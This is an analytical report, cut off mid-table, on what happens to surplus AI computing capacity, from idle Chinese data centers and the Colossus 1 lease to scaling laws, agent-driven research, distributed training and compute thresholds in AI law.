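In March 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources were unused. The magazine took the figure from Chinese news outlets, according to AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025). The claim later changed as people repeated it. *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), from the Chinese online newspaper 观察者网, describes a JPMorgan report citing an estimate that up to 80% of the country's data centers might be idle. The newspaper objects that the estimate counts AI centers together with supercomputers and ordinary data centers.

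Reuters gave a slightly higher estimate of use in July 2025, when four sources put utilization at around 20 to 30% (Malay Mail (2025)). In 2026, Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud put the average for AI centers at less than 30%, and 虎嗅网 explains how Zhang arrived at that:

0.5 (how fully loaded the GPUs are) × 0.6 (how efficiently they run) = 0.3

The article concludes that 70% of the compute is idle. By Zhang's own breakdown, however, the GPUs carry half of a full load and lose some speed to inefficiency. About half of the capacity would be free for other users, and recovering the capacity lost to inefficiency would take better software.

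The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, has figures with a clearer basis. In 2025, China's AI centers offered about 3.8 billion card-hours and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%. The unused 2.4 billion card-hours are equivalent to 274,000 chips running all year, slightly more than the number in Colossus 1.

These figures probably leave out many of China's AI chips, so the total surplus could be much larger than 274,000 chips. The 3.8 billion card-hours correspond to about 434,000 chips running all year. China's AI chips had a combined speed of 2,185 × 10^18 FLOP per second in June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to Xinhua's *中, 컴퓨팅 파워 '규모 경쟁' 넘어 '가치 경쟁'으로* (2026). That implies about 790 × 10^18 in June 2025. If 434,000 chips had supplied all of it, each would have had nearly twice the H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers. Many Chinese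 chips are slower than an H100, so the card-hours seem to cover only part of the stock.

The surplus began with data centers built with little regard for demand. Local governments, state-backed companies and property speculators launched more than 500 AI data center projects in 2023 and 2024, according to EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*. Procurement documents reviewed by Reuters show state investment in data centers rising from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. A project manager told Reuters that investors and local governments expected state bodies to buy the capacity and tended to build without considering market demand. Higher levels of government judged local officials by the money invested and the number of racks, as 虎嗅网's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) explains, so officials could meet their targets even if the buildings stood empty.

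Many of the centers are far from the demand for them. 郭 reports that western China has 32.6% of the country's AI computing capacity but only 11% of the demand. Data can take 100 milliseconds to travel between Shanghai and some of these regions, which is too slow for a self-driving car. But a person who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice that delay, and training has no customers waiting. Distance alone is therefore a weak explanation for idle AI chips. The shortage of skilled staff far from the big cities, which TechSpot also mentions, may matter more.

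The type of chip seems to matter most. According to 郭, centers with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips run close to full, and customers have already booked their new capacity, while most centers with lesser-known brands sit idle. US export controls had made the best Nvidia chips hard to buy, and officials tacitly told many government-backed projects to favor domestic chips. *Tech war* (Che, 2024) reports that domestic chips were harder to configure, especially in clusters of more than 10,000, and worked only with certain models. A developer would have to rewrite and test its software to use them, which may cost more than the rent it would save.

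A new data center in the city of Zhengzhou gave local technology companies free computing vouchers and still struggled to find users. Something other than the price of compute must have held those companies back, such as unsuitable chips or a lack of projects worth running.

The central government first tried to stop the surplus from growing. In 2025 the state planning agency began a nationwide assessment, tightened its scrutiny of new projects and barred local governments from taking part in small ones. Local governments and companies canceled more than 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023.

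The government is also trying to connect existing centers so that customers anywhere can rent their spare capacity. In 2025 an engineer at the government research institute described a plan to link public computing power nationwide by 2028. By October 2026 the network connected 578 pools of computing power across all 31 provinces, according to 郭, and 虎嗅网 estimates that it reaches about 70% of the country's AI compute. However, connecting the centers does not fix the problem of unsuitable chips, and efficiency falls sharply when one job runs on several makers' chips at once. The network therefore works best for small jobs that fit on one kind of chip.

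At a conference in November 2026, Zheng Zheng of a Shanghai network company said that the market lacked time-of-day pricing, which could move flexible work to quiet hours (Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*). Such pricing would suit jobs like generating training data, which can wait.

The surplus persists alongside a shortage of suitable chips. Leading computing platforms use 90 to 95% of their capacity, and Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that almost none of the cards in its cloud were idle. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rent computing power abroad because they can't get enough suitable chips at home. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) likewise attributes the idle lower-tier capacity to incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination with customers.

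China's experience is strong evidence that spare compute doesn't always go to frontier developers. Large Chinese developers wanted more compute and could pay for it, but they looked abroad while data centers at home sat partly idle for at least two years. China may still have absorbed a lot of compute overall. If the share in use stayed the same while the stock grew 2.8-fold, the compute in use also grew 2.8-fold.

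### Colossus 1

xAI built the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, to train its Grok models. In May 2026 SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, leased all of it to Anthropic. The site has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. An investment bank's estimate, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, divides these into about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. That comes to roughly 250,000 H100e, somewhat below other estimates but still equal to about a fifth of all the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

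One explanation for the surplus is that demand for Grok was weak, so SpaceX needed fewer chips to run it. Downloads fell from 20 million in January 2026 to 8.3 million in April, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, and Grok's users were only a fifth as likely as ChatGPT's to become paying customers.

The other explanation, from a Bloomberg report summarized by The Next Web, is that the site was poorly suited to training. SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models across Colossus 1 and two other sites, but delays in the connection between them, an aging network and a mixture of chip generations hindered this.

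Mixed chips slow down training because all the chips usually have to finish one step before any can start the next. If every chip gets the same amount of work, a GB200 finishes early and waits for the H100s. Tom's Hardware calls this effect "exponential" at the scale of Colossus 1, but the bank's own numbers suggest a modest loss. If all 220,000 GPUs ran at the speed of an H100, the site would do the work of 220,000 H100e instead of 250,000:

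1 − 220,000 / 250,000 = 12%

SpaceX could have reduced even this loss by giving the faster chips more work or leaving them out. Differences in chip speed therefore explain little of the 11% utilization reported for xAI's chips.

The network is a more likely cause. The sites have to exchange large volumes of results, so low bandwidth could delay each training step much more than distance would. The other two sites were more than ten miles away, but light covers ten miles of fiber in less than a tenth of a millisecond, which adds little to a step that takes seconds.

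SpaceX did not use Colossus 1 for frontier training because of the technical problems. Serving Grok needs much less communication between chips than training does, and SpaceX did not use the site for that because demand was weak. The Next Web attributes the lease to the technical problems rather than to surplus capacity, but if Grok had been as popular as Claude, SpaceX would probably have kept the site even with a poor network.

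Musk said that SpaceX had already moved training to its newer data center, Colossus 2, before agreeing to the lease (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). In its share sale prospectus, SpaceX described the deal as a way to earn money from "unused compute capacity" (The Deep Dive, *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*). Neither statement gives the number of idle chips or how long they were idle, but Anthropic expected to have the whole leased site within a month of the deal.

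Anthropic used the compute first for its customers. It said the new capacity would directly benefit Pro and Max subscribers, and it relaxed the limits on Claude Code and on developers' use of its most capable models. The site suits this work because many requests fit on a single server, so the slow connection between buildings hardly matters. That connection made Colossus 1 less useful for the most demanding research, which is also why it was available to Anthropic.

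The deal soon covered part of Colossus 2 as well. By June it included about 325,000 GPUs across both sites, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*. With 730 hours in a month, the price is

$1.25 billion / (325,000 × 730) = $5.27 per GPU-hour

One-year H100 contracts had cost $2.35 an hour in March. The GPUs from Colossus 2 are faster than H100s, but even if all of them were GB200s, Anthropic would be paying about $3.30 per H100-equivalent hour. SpaceX evidently did not have to sell its surplus cheaply, unlike the fiber companies after 2000.

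Either company could end the original agreements on 90 days' notice after the first three months, and Musk said SpaceX "might need it back" if compute became very scarce. In June, SpaceX told US regulators that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers if Anthropic left. SpaceX had a motive to say so, because it would have had to publish the contracts if it depended heavily on Anthropic. But the claim was plausible, since Google had also agreed to rent compute from SpaceX for $920 million a month.

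Later agreements were much larger. IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) reported a maximum of $84.5 billion in September. By late October the maximum was $120.5 billion, and Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month, 2.5 times the June rate, once it had all the capacity in December. The earliest either company could give notice to end the agreements was January 2027 for one and March 2027 for the other. In November, Musk said that Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts, according to International Business Times UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). That is over 30 times the capacity of Colossus 1.

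With these extensions, SpaceX is building new capacity that it can rent out, rather than finding a use for idle chips, and that capacity competes with its own AI work. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk has pushed aside internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine and warned engineers that they could be fired for wasting GPUs. Frontier developers as a group gain compute when Anthropic rents a chip that xAI could not use, but a chip that would have trained Grok only moves from one frontier developer to another. Capability may still rise in that case if Anthropic makes better use of the chip.

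### How the cases compare

| | Optical fiber | Ethereum chips | China's AI centers | Colossus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of surplus | About 97% of US long-distance fiber | Perhaps 9 to 30 million cards | 63% of counted card-hours in 2025 | Unknown share of 220,000 GPUs |
| Main cause | Traffic forecasts far too high | Ethereum ended mining | Building without customers, unsuitable chips | Poor network, few Grok users |
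| How long it lasted | Most of a decade | Months or years | At least two years, still going on | Unknown, then about a month to hand over |
| Who took it up | Internet and video companies | Gamers, other miners, a few AI clouds | Mostly nobody | Anthropic |
| Main use | Video and other internet traffic | Games | Little, apart from local AI services | Serving Claude users |
| Never used | An unknown number of strands | Old and worn cards, uncounted | 2.4 billion card-hours in 2025 alone | Hours lost before the lease |

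The size of a surplus doesn't reliably predict how quickly it will disappear. The surplus counted in China was only slightly larger than Colossus 1, but it lasted for years, while a customer rented Colossus 1 almost at once. Colossus 1 had popular chips, power, a single owner and a customer that needed to serve more users immediately. Many of the Chinese centers lacked at least one of these.

Demand also differed in strength. Anthropic leased Colossus 1 during a severe shortage, when it might have accepted a site with even greater faults. The mining cards became available just before the AI boom, and the fiber became available years before streaming video. The cases differ in too many ways to tell how much of the speed at Colossus 1 came from suitable hardware and how much from the shortage.

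These four cases were chosen because they are well known, so they can't be used to estimate how often spare compute reaches frontier developers. Reporters cover large, embarrassing surpluses, while a developer that moves its spare chips to research overnight has nothing to announce, so absorption looks rarer than it is. But companies also have little reason to publicize chips sitting in a warehouse, which makes absorption look more common.

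Four cases would be too few to show how often a frontier developer quickly takes over surplus capacity, even if they were a random sample. If the true share were half, a sample of four would contain at most one such case 31% of the time. If it were only 10%, the sample would contain at least one 34% of the time. The single success, at Colossus 1, fits either rate about equally well.

None of the four surpluses began with a fall in demand at a leading developer that had already paid for its chips. Grok's decline comes closest, but SpaceX had a competitor eager to rent the capacity it didn't need. If demand fell at several leading developers at once, the most obvious renters would have spare chips of their own.

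## Experiments on what extra compute adds to capability

Leasing Colossus 1 gave Anthropic about a fifth more compute than it had at the end of 2025. If a developer put that much spare compute into research, the gain in capability would depend on how it used the chips and whether they suited the work.

### Larger training runs

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. As training compute *C* grows, the loss falls roughly according to a scaling law:

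loss = E + a × C^(−α)

E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, called the reducible loss, shrinks by the same percentage each time compute doubles. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models on web text and found an α of 0.093, taking E as 1.9. A 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, which used different data, found an α of 0.154.

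| Increase in training compute | Fall in reducible loss if α = 0.093 | Fall in reducible loss if α = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% more | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| 2 times as much | 6% | 10% |
| 10 times as much | 19% | 30% |

Halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with the lower exponent and 90 times as much with the higher one.

A developer can get more from surplus compute by concentrating it in the final training run, because final runs take a small share of its compute. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, uses 6 of them for its final run and obtains 20 more. If it spreads the 20 evenly across all its work, the final run grows by 20% and its reducible loss falls by 2 or 3%. If it puts all 20 into the final run, the run becomes 4.3 times as large and its reducible loss falls by 13 to 20%. To do this, the developer would have to know months ahead that it could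 keep the chips.

The scaling law predicts loss, but capability can change by much more or much less than loss does. For example, a model that gets each step of a 100-step task right 98% of the time completes the whole task 13% of the time, and raising its per-step accuracy to 99% increases its completion rate to 37%.

In early 2025, larger pretraining runs looked like a poor use of compute. Many people found OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released that February, disappointing, which added to doubts about scaling inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one older base model, GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* attributes 18 months of OpenAI's gains to training done after pretraining, with more and more compute going to reinforcement learning. Extra compute can't explain all of those gains,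 since OpenAI was surely improving its methods and practice tasks too. SemiAnalysis adds that OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems, so larger runs may be worth more than they seemed to be in 2025.

Reinforcement learning has a different scaling law, because a model can't solve more than 100% of the problems in a test. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the share of problems solved to an S-shaped curve:

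score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that takes the model halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is. In an invented case with a start of 20%, a ceiling of 80% and B = 1, the model scores 50% at C_mid, 60% at 2 × C_mid and 73% at 8 × C_mid. Doubling compute again adds only 3 points.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that the curve usually flattens too late for training runs with limited compute to reach the plateau, and that may include most developers' runs. A simpler formula, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, fits the earlier part of the curve about as well as the formula with a plateau. Both formulas reliably predicted mathematics scores at up to twice the compute but did worse on coding and planning, so they are a weak basis for predicting the effect of ten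 times as much reinforcement learning.

Spare chips suit reinforcement learning better than pretraining. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts at tasks, which separate servers can do without exchanging much data. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning has a lower MFU (the share of chips' peak compute put to use) than pretraining, because generating attempts is inference, which uses chips less fully. Older chips could generate attempts if they had enough memory for the model, and a developer could return them to other work between attempts. Updating the model still needs well-connected chips.

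### Longer reasoning and more agents

A finished model can also use spare compute to try a problem many times. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 make it almost certain. In practice, attempts often fail for the same reason, so the gain is smaller. Extra attempts also help only if the right answer can be recognized, which is easy for a computer-checked proof and hard for a business plan.

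Letting a model reason for longer also has diminishing returns. On mathematics benchmarks, scores tend to rise by a similar amount each time the number of tokens doubles, so each gain requires twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured what longer reasoning adds to AI research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 planned machine-learning experiments, and the study recorded how much chip time the experiments needed to reach a given result. In one version, the model could not sit idle between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had ended. Under this rule, it often predicted numerical results before seeing them and listed in advance what would make it stop an experiment. It reached the same results with 1.38 times less experimental compute, but the total cost was 53% higher. The 95% confidence interval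 for the 1.38 figure runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra reasoning might not have helped.

In September 2026, OpenAI used much more inference, running about 10,000 AI agents at once, and solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, because the fluid's speed can then grow without limit in a finite time.

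OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that different groups of agents received different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof and others for a disproof. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. The agents finished the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and a computer-checked version took another 17 hours.

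The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, out of 300 billion on all the problems OpenAI tried. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, so the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). At October's rent of $2.74 an hour, $6.5 million would pay for 2.4 million H100-hours, or 27,000 H100s for 88 hours:

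$6.5 million / ($2.74 × 88) ≈ 27,000

That is about 1.5% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. The estimate is rough because public prices include a profit margin and the unreleased model the agents used may cost more per token. Still, it suggests that a modest surplus lasting less than four days can be enough for a major result.

The run doesn't isolate the effect of extra inference. OpenAI had been training the model only since August 28, and during the effort it switched the agents to a version with more training. OpenAI also did not report a comparison with fewer agents, so 1,000 might have been enough. Two outside mathematicians had been working on related problems with OpenAI's products. OpenAI considers it unlikely that data from their use helped to improve its models, but could not rule it out. Even so, OpenAI got the result by running a very capable general model on a large scale,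 without training a model specially for this problem.

Work like this puts little load on the links between servers. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages in 88 hours, or about nine per second, which is far less traffic than a training run produces. Each agent wrote around 40 tokens per second on average, so older chips would mainly have slowed the work. A developer could probably also pause such agents when customers need the chips, because an agent's progress is mostly text that can be saved.

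### Whether more chips can replace researchers

Economists measure how well one input, such as chips, can replace another, such as researchers, by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A common formula for research effort is

effort = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is research compute, L is labor and γ is the weight on compute. The table shows what happens when compute grows and labor doesn't, assuming equal weights and an even balance at the start.

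| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 2 times the compute | Effort with 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 times | 4.6 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.8 times |
| Close to 0 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The elasticity matters a great deal for a very large surplus of compute, but little for a doubling unless it is close to zero. A developer that starts out short of compute would gain more than the table shows, even at an elasticity near zero.

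Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One version of their model gave 2.58, which means compute can easily replace labor. The other gave −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically no different from zero, which would mean compute can't replace labor at all.

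The two versions give different results because they measure compute differently. One counts FLOP, which became much cheaper over the decade relative to researchers' pay, while companies used far more compute per employee. If FLOP are the right measure, companies were replacing researchers with cheaper compute, so the elasticity is high. The other version counts how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than pay. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that they could not replace large experiments with more researchers.

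The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments can substitute for large ones, and Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle it. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds constant the number of frontier-sized experiments, which the second version needs to measure. It is also at odds with Denain and Wu's later estimate that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments and other research as on final runs.

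Gundlach and colleagues offer more direct evidence on small experiments. They removed improvements such as newer activation functions and optimizers from a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of these improvements cut the compute needed for a given result by less than half, and all of them together cut it by less than a factor of ten. As a group, the changes made to the transformer since 2017 helped about equally at every size tested.

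The efficiency gain from replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer was larger at higher levels of performance. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a modest level and 29 times as efficient at reaching a better one. Extending the trend to 2023 levels of compute gives a factor of 352 for the switch to early transformers. Based on that estimate, the switch and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the efficiency gains the study could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

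A developer that tests ideas only on small spare clusters could therefore underrate the most valuable ones. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters and the factor of 352 comes from extending the trend far beyond that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats a shortage of training compute as a separate bottleneck, so a developer that finds a good idea on scattered chips may still have to wait for a large cluster.

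Improving data may be a better use for scattered chips. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compared better datasets with better model designs in small experiments covering 2019 to 2025. On a simple reading, most of the progress came from data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also considers this possible. One way to improve a dataset is to train a small model to predict which documents will be useful, then run it on every document. Slow chips in different places can run the model because each document is checked separately.

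### What AI agents can do with experimental compute

Whitfill and Wu's data end before AI did much of the labor. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* tests how well AI models now choose experiments. It has eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested proposes an experiment and a separate AI agent writes the code, so good programming can't make up for poor choices. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, or 120 hours in total. *TasteVal* compares the model's results with the best human attempt at each task, from 24 experts who worked under the same limits.

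The experts needed 2.3 times as much experimental compute as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If the advantage carried over to real research, Opus 5.5 would achieve more with one spare chip-hour than an expert would with two.

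But more chip time did not always help. Only 43% of attempts by Claude Fable 5.1 improved after the first 30 hours, so the last quarter of the compute added nothing in most of them. The figure for the older GPT-5 was 21%. Better models seem to get more out of additional experiments, which would make spare compute more valuable as AI improves.

Running the agents also takes compute. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, with at most $100 spent on the H100 and roughly two-thirds of the total spent on running the AI models that planned, coded and checked the experiments. A developer running experiments like these on 1,000 spare chips will also need a good deal of inference compute.

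Real research is harder than these tasks, which give quick and clear scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to estimate the drop precisely. The models also mostly combined or adjusted known methods. None of the 540 submissions the researchers classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the experts' final submissions.

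One spare H100 at a time is enough for experiments of this size, but it matters how the chip-hours are spread over time. A researcher who has one chip for 40 hours can learn from each result before planning the next experiment, whereas one who has 40 chips for an hour has to choose most of the experiments at once. *TasteVal* measures the first situation, so its results are weaker evidence about a large surplus that lasts only a night.

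### Training one model on scattered chips

Instead of exchanging results after every step, as in ordinary training, groups of chips in low-communication training work alone for longer:

1. Every group receives a copy of the same model and its own share of the data.
2. Each group trains its copy for a fixed number of steps without contacting the others.
3. It works out how far its copy has moved from the starting model and sends that difference to the others.
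4. The groups average the differences and use the average to update the starting model.
5. They all begin again from the updated model.

If the groups communicate every 30 steps instead of every step, they send a thirtieth as much data. Compressing the data can reduce the amount much further.

The largest training run over the internet as of March 2026 used this method. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200s could join, and an average of 17 participants contributed to each round. Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers in its update and rounded each to one of four values, which compressed the update more than 146-fold. It kept the rest and added most of it to its next update, so that small changes could build up.

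Each round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication over ordinary internet connections, so the chips were training about 94.5% of the time. The figure was 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet run with a model one-seventh the size.

Covenant-72B shows that the method works, but on a small scale. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of 10^25. The length of a round and the number of tokens in it suggest that training took about 80 days, so the same participants would have needed more than four years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Seventeen participants with eight B200s each have about 340 H100e in total, or 0.02% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025.

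The penalty for training outside a single cluster is hard to judge from Covenant-72B. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while two models of similar size trained on single clusters scored 65.5% and 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6%, while they scored 82.9% and 84.3%. All three models were trained on different data, and the other two were trained on more of it.

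Google has run better-controlled comparisons. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) compares the same models trained in the ordinary way and in eight separate groups, and reports little or no difference in quality at up to 9 billion parameters. For a 5-billion-parameter model, the average score on text tests was 70.1 with ordinary training and 69.8 with separate groups. Nobody has published such a comparison at the size of a frontier model, so training in separate groups could still lower quality at that size.

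The same study tested chips that are available only part of the time. It started with four groups of chips and added as many as twelve more for parts of the run, imitating chips that become free at night. When the extra chips quadrupled the total, the study's method cut training time by 38% and produced an equally good model, while ordinary training took only 20% less time. When they doubled the total, ordinary training became slightly slower, because adding chips and exchanging data over long distances takes time. Total compute was the same in every run, so the spare chips shortened training without improving the model. A developer could use the time saved to train for longer.

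Google also mixed two generations of its own chips, and the slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest. Making every group wait for the slowest wasted 16% of the chip time. Letting groups report when they were ready removed the waste but cut the model's average score on image tests from 37.6 to 25.7. A short waiting period, which let more groups take part in each update, brought the score back to 37.0 and still kept all the chips busy. Mixing old and new chips therefore need not be a serious problem, at least for a model with 2 billion parameters.

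Slow internet links can still reduce the time spent training or make the model worse. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), groups connected at 100 megabits per second trained for 36% of the time when they communicated every 100 steps. Communicating every 1,000 steps raised this to 85%, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 18.7 to 28.2. Heavily compressing the data sent between groups, as in Covenant-72B, avoids part of this trade-off.

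All these methods need each group of chips to be large enough to hold and train a whole copy of the model. That rules out former mining cards and most of the small clusters that companies leave idle. Several large data centers with poor connections between them would suit these methods much better. SpaceX had that problem with Colossus 1, and low-communication training might have let it use the site for frontier training.

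### Old chess programs on faster computers

Chess can be used to separate the effect of faster computers from that of better software, because old programs still run and ratings measure their strength precisely. In 2020, *Measuring hardware overhang* tested a modern program, Stockfish 8, with its search restricted to imitate slower machines. On the equivalent of a 1994 desktop computer, Stockfish matched the rating of Garry Kasparov, the world champion at that time. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, had needed a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips. Better software could therefore have made a 1994 desktop play far better than the programs of its time did.

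A follow-up in 2021, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, tried the reverse. It gave the 2013 version of Stockfish eight times as much compute, about as much as good desktop processors improved between 2013 and 2021. The old version gained 189 rating points, enough to score about 75% against the same version without the extra compute. It needed 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version.

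The gap between the two versions was 379 points on one rating list and 631 in Stockfish's own tests. The author concludes that hardware explains 30 to 50% of the progress in computer chess. That is probably too high, because both gaps compare the versions on similar hardware and so measure software alone. Total progress also includes the 189 points from faster machines, which makes hardware's share

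189 / (379 + 189) = 33%  or  189 / (631 + 189) = 23%

All the games were 30 seconds or less, and the shares might differ in longer ones. Further increases in hardware speed also add less and less. In another series of matches, doubling the positions searched per move from 8,000 to 16,000 added 237 points, while doubling them from 2 million to 4 million added 79.

The chess analogy fits longer reasoning in AI much better than it fits training. A chess program on a faster chip automatically plays better because it can examine more moves. A language model on a faster chip gives the same answer sooner, and improves only if the developer uses the saved time for more reasoning or attempts. The chess tests also leave out the experiments and data that developers need to build a better model.

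Modern AI is also harder to run on old hardware. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that uses a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach the same rating on a slow machine. Larger networks may not fit in an old computer's memory, and running the computer for longer does not solve that problem.

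## What spare compute means for legal thresholds on training

Laws that use compute to identify risky models mainly count training compute, so how spare compute affects them depends on whether developers use it for larger training runs or for experiments and inference.

### Thresholds in December 2026

| Law | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | In force |
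| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| US FRONTIER Act | 10^26 FLOP when introduced in July 2026 | Bill in Congress |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 FLOP, plus a separate rule for large clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, though the developer can argue that it is an exception. The European Commission can also add a smaller but equally capable model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers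 up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

California's threshold is ten times as high, at 10^26 FLOP. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires any developer that trains a model above this threshold to publish a short report with each new model and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

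The amended bill published by the New York State Senate uses the same two numbers, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives 15 days. Governor Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

No federal law sets a training threshold. In December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three later proposals in Congress that would instead create a regulator to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

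The laws also differ in which compute they count. California and New York count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Recital 111 of the EU Act, part of its explanatory introduction, also names the generation of synthetic data, which California's text doesn't mention. Generating training data is one of the easiest jobs to give spare chips, and compute used this way counts toward the EU threshold.

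No threshold counts the compute used to serve customers. But California requires large developers above its threshold to send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which covers some inference. If one of these developers used its spare chips to run thousands of AI research agents, it would not cross another threshold, but it would have to assess what those agents might do.

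### How quickly 200,000 chips could reach a threshold

If 1% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were idle, that would be 200,000 chips. Suppose someone connected them in one cluster and trained a single model at 40% MFU:

200,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 7.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second

The cluster would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 35 hours and 10^26 in 15 days. After 30 days it would reach about 2 × 10^26. The thresholds therefore look easy to cross with idle chips.

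However, a threshold applies to one model at a time, so the arrangement of the chips matters as much as their number.

| Arrangement of 200,000 idle H100s | Time for a single model to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
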